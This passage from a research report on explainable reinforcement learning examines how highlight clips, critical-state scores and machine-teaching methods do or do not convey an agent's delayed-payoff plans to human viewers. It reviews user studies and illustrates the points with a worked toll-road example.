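| 20 tolls, prize of 50, no exits | 4.09, at the entrance | the first 11 tolls | shown | missing |

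With these settings, a clip built around the prize shows the whole plan if there are at most 29 tolls, while one built around the entrance shows it only if there are at most ten. Whether the agent could have left the road determines which clip the viewer gets, even though the agent never leaves it.

The online version does worse on the road with 20 tolls and exits. This assumes that each simulation starts with nothing in memory and no gap left over from the previous one. (The published pseudocode resets neither, so taken literally it could finish a clip with the opening states of the next game.) The first five simulations produce five clips built around the entrance, because the algorithm accepts any state while the summary still has room, and the gap then covers the rest of each trip. The next five simulations replace these clips with ones built around the state after the first toll, and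 the selected state keeps moving forward by one toll every five simulations. After 50 simulations, all five clips centre on the state after nine tolls. Each shows the entrance and all 20 tolls but ends one step before the prize, which would first have appeared in a clip from the 51st simulation.

### Making the clips differ from each other

Viewers learn little more from five clips of the same event than from one. In the offline calculation, every trip down the road is identical, so the five highest-scoring states are the prize from five different trips. Amir and Amir recognised that important states often resemble each other, so they wrote a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state's score with that of the most similar state already in the summary, instead of with the lowest score in the summary. If the new state scores higher, its clip replaces the similar one. A less important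 state can therefore stay in the summary as long as nothing similar outscores it.

The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between them when each state is a list of numbers. The choice of measure matters for delayed-payoff strategies. On the road with exits, a later toll booth always scores higher than an earlier one, so a later booth will replace the entrance if the two count as similar. The entrance can stay in the summary with the prize if the measure separates it from the booths because a point is available there.

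On the 60-toll road, this would give viewers two useful clips. One would show the decision to enter and the first 11 tolls, and the other would show the last 29 tolls and the prize. The summary would include both the loss and the gain but omit the 20 tolls in between, and viewers would have no indication that both clips came from the same trip.

### Other ways to score a state

Amir and Amir warn that their score may make little sense when an agent has many actions to choose from, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Septon and colleagues encountered this problem in Ms. Pac-Man. Their version of the game accepts nine actions, including four diagonal moves that it converts into ordinary ones. The agents often ignored these redundant actions, which always had low Q-values. If the score subtracts the lowest Q-value, an action the agent ignores can determine how important a state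 appears.

For Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value, following Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They kept the original formula for the highway simulation, which has only five actions.

The choice of formula can determine whether viewers see the prize. Suppose the toll-road agent could also crash into a barrier at the entrance and lose 100 points. With the original formula, the entrance would score 105.09, more than the 50 at the prize. Even with exits at every booth, the clip would then show the entrance and 11 tolls but no prize. The clip would change even though the agent never crashes and behaves as it did before. With the second-best formula, the entrance scores 4.09 again and the clip covers the whole road.

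If two equally good lanes lead onto the road, the second-best formula gives the decision to enter a score of 0, because the best and second-best actions have the same Q-value. It does so even though taking the point instead of entering would reduce the return by 4.09.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would have a much worse result than acting well:

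maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. One disastrous action among many lowers the average less than it lowers the minimum.

Huang and colleagues also give a rule that needs no Q-values. A state is critical if the agent's choice of action there is nearly certain, meaning that the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the actions, is below a threshold. The rule depends on how the agent was trained. An agent trained only to maximise its return may always choose the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train their agents with a bonus for randomness, so that the agents act randomly where the choice hardly matters and consistently where it does. In practice, they found the Q-value rule more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of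 its environment to collect the bonus.

For a driving task, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the 10% of states with the highest scores. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and showed people how the policy acted in the most critical state of each cluster. The clustering has much the same purpose as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but discarding the other 90% of states beforehand can already have removed the start of a plan.

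In the toll road with exits, there are only two actions, so the best Q-value minus the average is exactly half of I(s) and ranks the states in the same order. A trip has 21 states, so 10,000 steps cover about 476 trips. The top 1,000 states would be the prize, the last toll and a few examples of the toll before that. The entrance would be dropped before the clustering began, so no choice of clusters could include it.

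Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must know the task well and must infer, from the few states they saw, which others the agent treats as critical. Otherwise they won't notice that a critical state is missing. Someone who sees an agent collect a prize would have to guess that it had accepted a loss earlier to get it. Huang and colleagues, however, wanted to help people know when to trust an agent and when to take control, and when a car must brake for a pedestrian, the consequence comes soon after the decision.

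### Scores that depend on the agent's own estimates

All scores based on Q-values depend on what the agent expects, which may be wrong. Amir and Amir point out that different agents may rate different states as important, and that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. They suggest combining the scores of several agents.

This limits what viewers can learn from a clip about an agent that plans badly. An agent might expect a prize of 50 from a road that ends in a prize of 5. On the road without exits, its entrance scores 4.09, the same as for an agent that has estimated the prize correctly. Both clips show 11 tolls and then stop, so viewers cannot tell the far-sighted agent from the mistaken one. On the road with exits, the clip reaches the end, so viewers can see the mistake if the size of the prize is visible.

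Clips do not always show the size of a reward. Amir and Amir left the running score out of their Pac-Man clips so that people would judge the agents by their behaviour. This was reasonable for their test, because people had to work out which agent played better and the score might have revealed the answer. On the toll road, leaving out the score would hide the only direct evidence that each booth takes a point from the agent.

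Amir and Amir also mention that importance could be computed for an entire trajectory instead of a single state. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a case where this would matter. Two driving agents reach the same state, and one wants to overtake on the left, the other on the right. Each gives the other's choice a low Q-value, so the decision appears important. A few steps later, both are back in the same position, and the choice has had almost no effect. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the states the agents reach after their choices diverge, an early example of scoring a stretch of behaviour instead of one moment.

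Unlike the disagreement in their example, which only looks important, the toll road's losses matter but look unimportant. Each booth on its own shows only a small loss, and if the agent cannot leave, each booth also has an importance of 0, even though the tolls together make up all the losses the plan accepts.

### Clips that do not fit together

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) criticise HIGHLIGHTS and critical states more broadly in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (which shares its main title with the later survey by Saulières). They write that these scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour, meaning states in which the agent could do far worse than its best action. They consider this useful when the stakes are high, but not for understanding how the behaviours fit together. In their view, the problem grows with the complexity of the environment, because the clips may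 be too far apart in time for viewers to interpret usefully.

Milani and colleagues argue this but do not test it on people. The design of HIGHLIGHTS supports their argument. For each clip, the algorithm stores the states, the actions and the importance score, but not which simulation the clip came from or when in that simulation it occurred. The summary therefore lacks the information needed to put two clips in order or to show whether the second resulted from the first. Adding a game number and a time to each clip would be simple and would show whether an early loss and a later gain belong to the same trajectory, though not whether the loss was necessary for the gain.

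The criticism applies less to short plans. The clip of the 20-toll road with exits shows the decision, the losses and the gain in their original order, so viewers don't have to connect it to anything else. How well a clip preserves a delayed-payoff strategy depends largely on how long the plan is relative to the clip.

### Longer clips and their price

Later studies have often used shorter clips, although the obvious remedy is to make them longer. Septon and colleagues showed 10 states on each side of the important one. Amitai and Amir used clips of 20 states for a highway simulation and 10 for Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The table applies these settings to the 20-toll road with exits, where the clip centres on the prize.

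| Settings | States per clip | States before the important one | What the clip would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, Ms. Pac-Man | 40 | 29 | the entrance, all 20 tolls and the prize |
| Septon and colleagues | 21 | 10 | the last 10 tolls and the prize |
| Amitai and Amir, highway | 20 | 9 | the last 9 tolls and the prize |
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | 10 | 4 | the last 4 tolls and the prize |

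Only the longest clip includes the decision to enter. The shorter clips may still have suited their own tasks, because a step can cover much more activity in one simulation than in another. In the highway simulation that Septon and colleagues used, for example, a drive lasts at most 80 steps, so 21 states cover about a quarter of it.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) offers some support for longer clips, although it had a different aim. People rated clips of simulated robots so that a program could learn a reward function from the ratings. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that learns to hop, the researchers considered 50 steps too short to judge the behaviour and allowed up to 200. They did not go much further because longer clips tend to make learning harder for the program. The clip length was a design choice and did not come from comparing how well people understood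 clips of different lengths. The raters also had to judge how good the behaviour was, which is easier than working out what a temporary loss is for.

Longer clips also take more time to watch. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, or 200 in total. A clip needs 61 states to show the 60-toll road from the entrance to the prize. Five such clips would contain 305 states and take about 50% longer to watch at the same speed. If the total had to stay at 200, only three would fit, and viewers would see fewer different situations.

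Showing a complete plan takes more viewing time when the agent is more patient. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away still has 13% of its value, so a large enough reward can justify a plan of that length. One clip of the whole plan would use all the available viewing time. Faster playback would save time, but viewers might miss the small losses they need to notice.

A longer clip also has to extend in the right direction. On the 20-toll road without exits, the clip starts at the entrance, so allowing more states before the important one adds nothing. The clip would need 20 states after the entrance instead of 10 to include the prize. The maker of a summary could choose suitable numbers of states before and after the important one if they knew how long the agent's plans take and whether the highest score comes at the start or the end. HIGHLIGHTS does not estimate either of these, and uses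 the same two numbers for every clip.

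## What do people conclude from highlight clips?

Experiments are needed to find out what viewers conclude from a clip, because calculation can only show what the clip contains. Since 2018, researchers have tested highlight clips on several hundred people, most of them paid online participants who watched agents play simple games or drive simulated cars. The clips usually helped people tell better agents from worse ones, but this does not show that they understood why an agent accepts a loss.

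### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Ms. Pac-Man agents that differed only in how long they had trained. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants learned the rules, passed a quiz and then watched pairs of summaries without seeing the score. For each pair, they chose the agent they would want to play for them, and they earned 10 cents each time they picked the higher scorer.

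In the first experiment, 40 people compared agents using HIGHLIGHTS summaries and two simpler kinds, one made of the first clips of the agent's play and the other of clips picked at random. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If, for example, viewers of the simpler summaries had been right half the time, viewers of HIGHLIGHTS would have been right about 92% of the time in the first comparison and 70% in the second.

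The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents played too similarly for people to tell them apart easily from any summary, and that the weakest and strongest differed so much that people could tell them apart even from random clips.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids showing similar moments. On the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. The two versions did not differ significantly on the other pairs, and both did better than random clips.

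Viewers' comments suggest that they made the hard choice from what happened to each agent in the clips. Several noted that ghosts caught the weaker agent in one of its clips, or that the stronger agent ate ghosts in its clips. A viewer can rank two agents on such evidence without knowing what either is planning, so succeeding at this task does not require understanding delayed payoffs.

### When good play looks reckless

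Opening clips misled viewers most about the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Participants often described the better agent as risky, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game first. Amir and Amir hypothesize that the best agent took more risks early on and that viewers judged it worse for doing so.

This is what one would expect if viewers mistook the early losses of a good strategy for bad play, but the experiment does not establish that they did. Amir and Amir did not report how much risk each agent took, or check whether the early risks led to later points. The best agent may have gone closer to ghosts only because it was good at escaping. The cause of the error would be clearer on the toll road. With 60 tolls, an opening clip of 40 states would show a loss in every state.

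Some viewers did recognise a risk taken for a gain. When participants rated how helpful summaries were, one wrote that a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 400-game agent showed how well the agent "baited the ghosts and then was able to snack on them". Another praised a HIGHLIGHTS summary for showing how good the agent was at leading the ghosts. Letting ghosts come close is dangerous until Pac-Man eats a power pellet, but the whole manoeuvre fits in one clip, so viewers could see the danger and then the reward.

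These are individual comments, and the study does not report how many people noticed the same thing. The agent also may not have had the plan the viewer saw. Ghosts in this version chase Pac-Man 80% of the time, so an agent that just lingers near a pellet will appear to lure them.

Viewers' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. In the second, people comparing the weakest and strongest agents were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with basic HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers consider a short summary sufficient because they do not know what it omits.

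### Describing what an agent is after

Huber and colleagues asked people to describe agents' strategies and to choose between the agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for the same number of steps but with different rewards. One received the normal game rewards, another received rewards only for eating power pellets, and the third received the normal rewards plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

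Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary. The clips came either from important states, chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, or from randomly sampled ones. Two of the four kinds also had saliency maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's decision. Every summary had five clips, each showing the selected state and ten states on either side of it. A clip lasted just under three seconds.

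For each agent, participants described its strategy in their own words and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pellets. They gained points for selecting relevant objects and lost points for selecting irrelevant ones. They then chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents.

| Summary | Correct choices between agents | Average object score |
|---|---|---|
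| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| Important clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, important clips led to significantly better results on both tasks. With maps, only the difference in object scores was significant. The maps produced no significant improvement. They may have helped people who saw important clips write better descriptions, which scored an average of 2.13 compared with 1.50, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.088).

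The scoring of the written descriptions did little to measure whether people grasped a plan. A coder sorted the statements in each answer into 16 groups, which the researchers counted as correct, neutral or wrong for each agent. For the agent with normal rewards, mentioning that it ate power pellets was neutral, and mentioning that it ate blue (edible) ghosts earned a point. A viewer who wrote that the agent ate pellets *in order to* eat ghosts therefore got the same score as one who listed the two activities separately.

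At least one viewer described an agent as "not planning ahead". The researchers grouped this comment with comments about random movement and gave it no credit, whichever agent it described.

The agent rewarded only for power pellets comes closer to testing whether people understand a payoff. For the normal agent, eating a pellet also makes it possible to eat ghosts, which are worth more. To tell the two agents apart, viewers must notice whether the agent chases ghosts after eating a pellet. Participants who saw important clips identified the agents' specific goals more often, so clips can help people infer such goals when the payoff follows within seconds. But eating a pellet gains points immediately, so even here viewers did not have to explain a loss.

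### Four short clips or one long sequence

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing what to show in summaries of agents playing Frogger. Most of the summaries consisted of four 21-step clips, or 84 steps in total. One showed a single continuous sequence of up to 80 steps, so it took about the same time to watch.

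The sequence starts in a state where the agent's expected return is no higher than in any state that can come next, and ends in one where it is at least as high as in any that can come next. Sequeira and Gervasio chose the longest such sequence. On the toll road, expected return rises from the entrance to the prize, so if the data came only from the trained agent, the method would show the whole trip, even on the road with 60 tolls.

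Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, after removing those who did badly on a quiz or finished too quickly. Each participant saw six of the 11 summary types, with three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. One agent was well tuned. Another reacted to cars that were still far away, which made it too cautious. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200, and never reached the other side.

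Participants rated how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed. The table shows how much their view of the three agents' relative abilities differed from the agents' actual results. A score of 0 means the two patterns matched, and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| What the summary showed | Steps | Error about levels reached | Error about need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
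| One sequence from a low point to a high point | up to 80 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Separate clips of low and high points | 84 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Separate clips of common and rare situations | 84 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Separate clips of low points only | 84 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 126 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

In these studies, the first two rows come closest to testing whether it helps to show a plan without breaks. Both summaries drew on low and high points and were about equally long, but only one showed how the agent moved between those points. The results were almost the same, probably because viewers did not need to see this to rank the agents. There was also no real sacrifice in the game for them to recognise. Every step earned −1 whatever the frog did, and reaching a lily pad earned 5,000, so crossing the road delayed a reward without giving one up.

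Viewers were most confident after watching the sequence and least confident after the mixture of six kinds of clip. Yet when the researchers assessed each agent separately, the sequence gave viewers an inaccurate idea of how far the over-cautious agent could get. On another scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.91 for the sequence and 0.48 for clips of low points. A sequence that always ends at a high point is also biased, because it never shows a plan that fails.

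Viewers saw that the agent with the large river penalty performed badly, but they did not work out what it was avoiding. Its summaries gave them the impression that it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was that it would not jump onto the logs.

Sequeira and Gervasio measured the agent's need for practice in each part of the game by the number of deaths there. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so a viewer who correctly said that it needed practice there would have increased the measured error.

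### Deciding when to take control

Delayed payoffs matter most when someone has to decide whether to stop an agent, because the early part of a good plan can seem to justify intervening. Huang and colleagues studied this decision using critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

Their first experiment had 72 participants and used Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Most groups saw a small set of states that were supposedly critical to the agent. One set was correct, and each of the others had a single flaw. Another group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. Stated trust was significantly lower than with the correct set only when the agent took a wrong action in one of the states. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce trust. This is a bad sign for delayed-payoff strategies, because a summary that omits the decision to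 enter the toll road has the same flaw.

The second experiment compared two driving policies that performed almost equally well overall. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. The less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw critical states, random states or one minute of continuous driving, then said whether they would take control in various situations.

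Only participants who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also intervened less overall than the other two groups. They reported more trust in the better policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a summary can reveal differences that are hard to see in an agent's average performance. However, the policies differed in training time, not in how far ahead they looked.

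Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed summaries to help people decide when to take over from an agent. In their model, each takeover lasts a fixed number of steps and carries a penalty. They tested the idea with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but could only accelerate or only brake in the leftmost lane.

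An algorithm searched for sets of five recorded drives from which a program could learn to predict the car's behaviour elsewhere. The 160 participants saw either a set that was good for this purpose or one that was not. From each of several pairs of paused driving scenes, they then chose the scene in which they would take over from the car. Those who had seen the better set scored higher on the five questions that had a correct answer (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

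In a pilot study, people were asked to pick out the summarised agent from several others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes. A dramatic event can therefore distract people from other evidence about an agent's policy. Viewers might also give too much weight to a visible loss such as a toll, although tolls are less dramatic than crashes.

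In the main study's scored questions, the right choice was always the scene in which the car was about to act badly. Participants had to learn where the agent was unreliable, but they never had to leave the agent alone because an apparent mistake would pay off later.

A supervisor of the toll-road agent would need to make that judgement. Suppose they stop the agent after ten tolls and take it off the road. The agent avoids the remaining ten tolls but loses the prize. With γ = 0.95, continuing has a return of 21.9 and leaving has a return of 0, so the intervention loses 21.9 points before subtracting any penalty for intervening, though a supervisor who had seen only tolls would think it had helped.

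### Predicting what the agent will do next

People need to understand an agent's plan to predict its next action in some situations but not in others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used prediction to measure how well people generalise from a summary. The researchers tested people on grid worlds and an HIV treatment simulator, disguising the names of the disease and drugs so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some summaries consisted of runs of only three or four steps, too short to show both the beginning and end of a longer plan.

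Someone who has watched the toll-road agent pay ten times can predict an eleventh payment by continuing the pattern. Asking the viewer what the agent will do at the entrance becomes informative if the road changes. The table gives the correct answers for three agents, each of which can take 1 point instead of entering.

| Road | Patient agent (γ = 0.95) | Less patient agent (γ = 0.90) | Agent that likes paying |
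|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tolls of 1, prize of 50 | enters | enters | enters |
| 20 tolls of 1, prize of 50 | enters | takes the point | enters |
| 20 tolls of 3, prize of 50 | takes the point | takes the point | enters |
| 20 tolls of 1, no prize | takes the point | takes the point | enters |

A viewer who thinks the patient agent likes paying will get the last two roads wrong, but one who understands that it pays to reach the prize can get them right if they know enough about the sizes of the tolls and the prize.

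### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a far-sighted agent with an equally skilled short-sighted one. Such a study may exist, but it would be unusual in this literature. The closest is *From Actions to Words* (2025), in which participants matched written summaries to videos of a goal-directed, a short-sighted and a random agent. People can do this by recognising how an agent moves, without knowing what it gives up or why.

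It is hard to make the two agents equally skilled. On the original toll road, the patient agent finishes with 30 points and the less patient one with 1. A gap would appear with other numbers too, because an agent that discounts later rewards will accept tolls before a prize only if this brings a higher total than taking the point. To equalise the total scores, an experimenter could add a second stage to the game and give the patient agent enough random errors there to lose 29 more points than the other. Viewers could then no longer treat patience as a sign of a higher score. The clips would have to come from the road, so that the added errors did not reveal which agent was which.

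*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) showed 31 students videos of two agents playing the Atari game Breakout. The agents behaved almost identically in the videos, but one was overfitted, meaning that it had learned to rely on clues that would not be available elsewhere. From the videos alone, 48.4% of the students thought the overfitted agent had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the other. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% chose the overfitted agent and 58.1% chose the other. All the students saw the plain videos first, so seeing them a second time may account for part of the improvement.

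An experiment on delayed payoffs could avoid that problem by assigning people to separate groups. One group would watch a complete trip along the toll road, and the other would watch the same steps cut into clips and mixed with clips from other trips. Both groups would watch for the same length of time, see the size of every toll and prize, and know that the agent had finished training and was not acting at random. If the first group predicted behaviour on the altered roads more accurately, it would probably be because they had seen how the loss and the gain were connected.

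The experiment should also include an agent that accepts losses because it wrongly expects a large prize. Otherwise, viewers could succeed by assuming that every loss has a good reason.

Another group could see the kind of summary Amitai and Amir developed, which runs two agents in parallel and shows where their choices differ. In their experiments, it helped people compare agents better than HIGHLIGHTS did. On the toll road, this summary would show the entrance, where the patient agent pays the toll and the less patient one takes the point. Viewers would see what the patient agent had turned down, but would still need to see the prize to understand why.

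## Can examples be chosen so that the viewer works out the objective?

HIGHLIGHTS selects moments in which the agent has a lot to lose, regardless of what viewers already believe. In *machine teaching*, the maker of a summary models how a viewer generalises from examples, then searches for the examples from which that viewer would best infer the agent's reward function or policy. Both approaches can produce sequences of states and actions, and Saulières groups them together.

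*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* gives the problem this form:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all sets T with |T| = k

T is a set of k state-action pairs, as in Amir and colleagues' definition of a summary. The new element is M, the model of the viewer. π̂(T, M) is the policy this viewer would reconstruct from the examples, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

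Choosing examples that help a viewer work out the agent's objective could suit strategies that accept losses now for gains later, because a viewer who knows what the agent values and how far ahead it looks can work out parts of its plan that no clip shows.

### How the viewer's beliefs change

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied the idea to a simulated self-driving car, a year before the study of critical states. Their car's reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance to another car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The viewer knows the features but not their weights, written θ. The method has four steps:

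1. Assume that the viewer starts with a probability P(θ) for each candidate set of weights.
2. For each possible traffic situation, calculate the trajectory ξ that is best under the car's true weights, θ*.
3. Calculate what the viewer would believe after seeing the trajectories chosen so far:

   P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

4. Add the situation that raises the probability of θ* the most. Repeat until there are ten examples or no further example helps.

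The key term is P(ξ | θ), the probability the viewer assigns to trajectory ξ if the car has weights θ. For an exact viewer, it is 1 if the trajectory is the best possible under θ and 0 otherwise, so each example rules out all weights under which the car could have done even slightly better.

People cannot judge trajectories this precisely, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate viewers, who compare the trajectory they see with the one they would expect under θ. Some of these viewers eliminate θ if the difference d exceeds a threshold. Others make θ less likely by a factor of e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly differences count. The difference can be a gap in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, or a change in strategy, such as merging ahead of a car instead of behind it.

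### Two toll roads

None of the studies in this section used the toll road, so the illustration below is original to this report. It applies the exact viewer's rule to the discount factor instead of the reward weights. The viewer knows the tolls, the prizes and the point available at the entrance, and knows that the agent always makes the best choice. The viewer considers ten discount factors equally likely, from 0.90 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The true value is 0.95.

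Each road has 20 tolls of 1 point, but the prizes differ. An agent enters if the prize is at least

(1 + discounted tolls) / γ²⁰

This gives a minimum of 44.2 for γ = 0.94, 38.6 for γ = 0.95 (as already found) and 33.8 for γ = 0.96.

| What the viewer sees | Values of γ ruled out | Values left | Probability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters for a prize of 50 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 1/6 |
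| Agent enters for a prize of 50, five times | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Agent enters for a prize of 40 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1/5 |
| Agent takes the point when the prize is 38 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 1/6 |
| Agent enters for 40 and takes the point when the prize is 38 | all except 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The viewer learns nothing new from seeing the original road again. From the three roads, Huang and colleagues' selection rule would pick the one with the prize of 40 first and the one with the prize of 38 second, then stop. If γ could take any value between 0 and 1, these two choices would narrow it to between about 0.947 and 0.951.

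The pair of roads also gives better evidence of the link between loss and gain than a complete recording of one trip, because a viewer of that recording couldn't rule out that the agent likes paying. An agent that liked paying would also enter for a prize of 38. When the agent refuses and only the prize has changed, the viewer can tell that it pays to get the prize.

HIGHLIGHTS would probably choose neither decision. The entrance has an importance of 0.51 when the prize is 40 and 0.21 when it is 38, compared with 4.09 on the original road. Close decisions show the most about how an agent weighs losses against gains, but they score low because the agent loses little by choosing wrongly.

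A viewer who reasons approximately learns less. Suppose the viewer keeps any discount factor under which the observed choice would lose the agent less than 2 points. Both new roads together leave three of the ten values (0.94, 0.95 and 0.96), while the original road alone would leave eight.

### What people learned about the car

Huang and colleagues tested their method with 21,216 possible traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In most of them, the two cars never had to interact. The others called for merging, dealing with a slower car ahead, or dealing with a tailgater, and the car had two possible strategies for each.

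The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Participants watched examples chosen for one type of viewer, then faced six new situations. In each, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their confidence counted in their favour if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

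For the exact viewer, the algorithm selected only one example, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced a slightly different trajectory in that situation. People did significantly better with examples chosen for an approximate viewer who eliminates weights when the expected path is physically too far from the observed one (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison because it had performed best of the five approximate ones, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The number of examples made almost no difference to performance (r = 0.03).

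In a follow-up, 28 people saw eight randomly chosen situations. The best set of taught examples did better than the random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that people who had seen only one of the two strategies for a manoeuvre tended to assume the car would always use it. These people predicted the other strategy worse than people who had seen no example of that manoeuvre.

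The researchers then added examples until the summary covered every strategy, and tested this new version on another group. The new version beat the random examples (p = 0.049), although the result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly beat the original random examples.

This matters for delayed payoffs because a summary could easily show an agent accepting losses without showing it refuse any. Viewers who see the agent enter several toll roads may conclude that it always enters. Seeing it refuse the road with a prize of 38 would correct that belief, even if they never worked out a discount factor.

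### Viewers who copy instead of inferring

People may also predict an agent's actions without thinking about its goals, by finding the most similar situation in the summary and expecting the same action. Researchers call this *imitation learning*.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* compares summaries made for a viewer who imitates the agent with summaries made for one who infers its rewards. For the reward-inferring viewer, an algorithm chose short trajectories that together ruled out as many wrong reward functions as possible. For the imitating viewer, another algorithm repeatedly added the state-action pair that most reduced the viewer's errors in the remaining states.

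The researchers first used programs as viewers in three domains. One was a 9 × 9 grid with five colours of tile, each with its own reward. Another was a small Pac-Man game with one food pellet and one ghost. The third was an HIV simulator in which the agent chose whether to give each of two drugs based on six measurements. A program usually reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for the method it used. But in Pac-Man, the reward-inferring program did about equally well with either summary.

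Next, 147 people saw summaries from the grid or the HIV simulator and predicted nine actions. The table compares their accuracy with that of the programs on the same predictions.

| Domain | Summary made for | Imitating program | Reward-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
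| Grid | reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV simulator and 20% in the grid. In the HIV simulator, 78% of people reported making their predictions by some form of imitation, and only one person reported inferring what the treatment was for. They did significantly better with the summary made for imitation. In the grid, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there, even among people who inferred rewards.

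Grid participants who inferred rewards predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who imitated. This does not prove that inferring rewards caused the better predictions, because people who found the task easier may also have been more likely to think about goals.

Imitation works only when new toll roads resemble the examples. Someone who has seen the agent enter for a prize of 40 and refuse for 38 can predict that it will enter for 45 and refuse for 30. The agent also enters a road with 5 tolls and a prize of 9, because entering has a return of 2.4 at γ = 0.95. A viewer who goes by the size of the prize will expect it to refuse. To predict that it enters, the viewer has to weigh the tolls against the prize.

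### Teaching against what the viewer expects

An example is most informative when it contradicts something the viewer believed. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model the *counterfactuals* a viewer imagines, meaning the other things the robot might have done. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's trajectory with versions in which it changes one action and then acts as well as possible. Some of these make no sense to a person, such as avoiding one patch of mud and then driving through another.

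Lee and colleagues instead sample reward functions that the viewer might believe in and calculate the complete route the viewer would expect under each. They then show the route that rules out the largest share of the reward functions the viewer still considers possible.

Their example resembles the two toll roads. A delivery robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes two extra actions to avoid mud, so a viewer might expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. In the next example, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through it. The detour sets a lower limit on the penalty for mud, and the direct route sets an upper limit.

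In a study with 216 participants, people watched robots in three simple domains and then predicted their routes in new layouts. On hard tests, they got 44% right after examples chosen with counterfactuals in mind and 37% right after examples chosen the standard way. On easy tests, they did better after the standard examples, with 90% right compared with 83%. Overall, the two methods did not differ significantly, and people reported more mental effort with the counterfactual examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have departed too far from what viewers expected.

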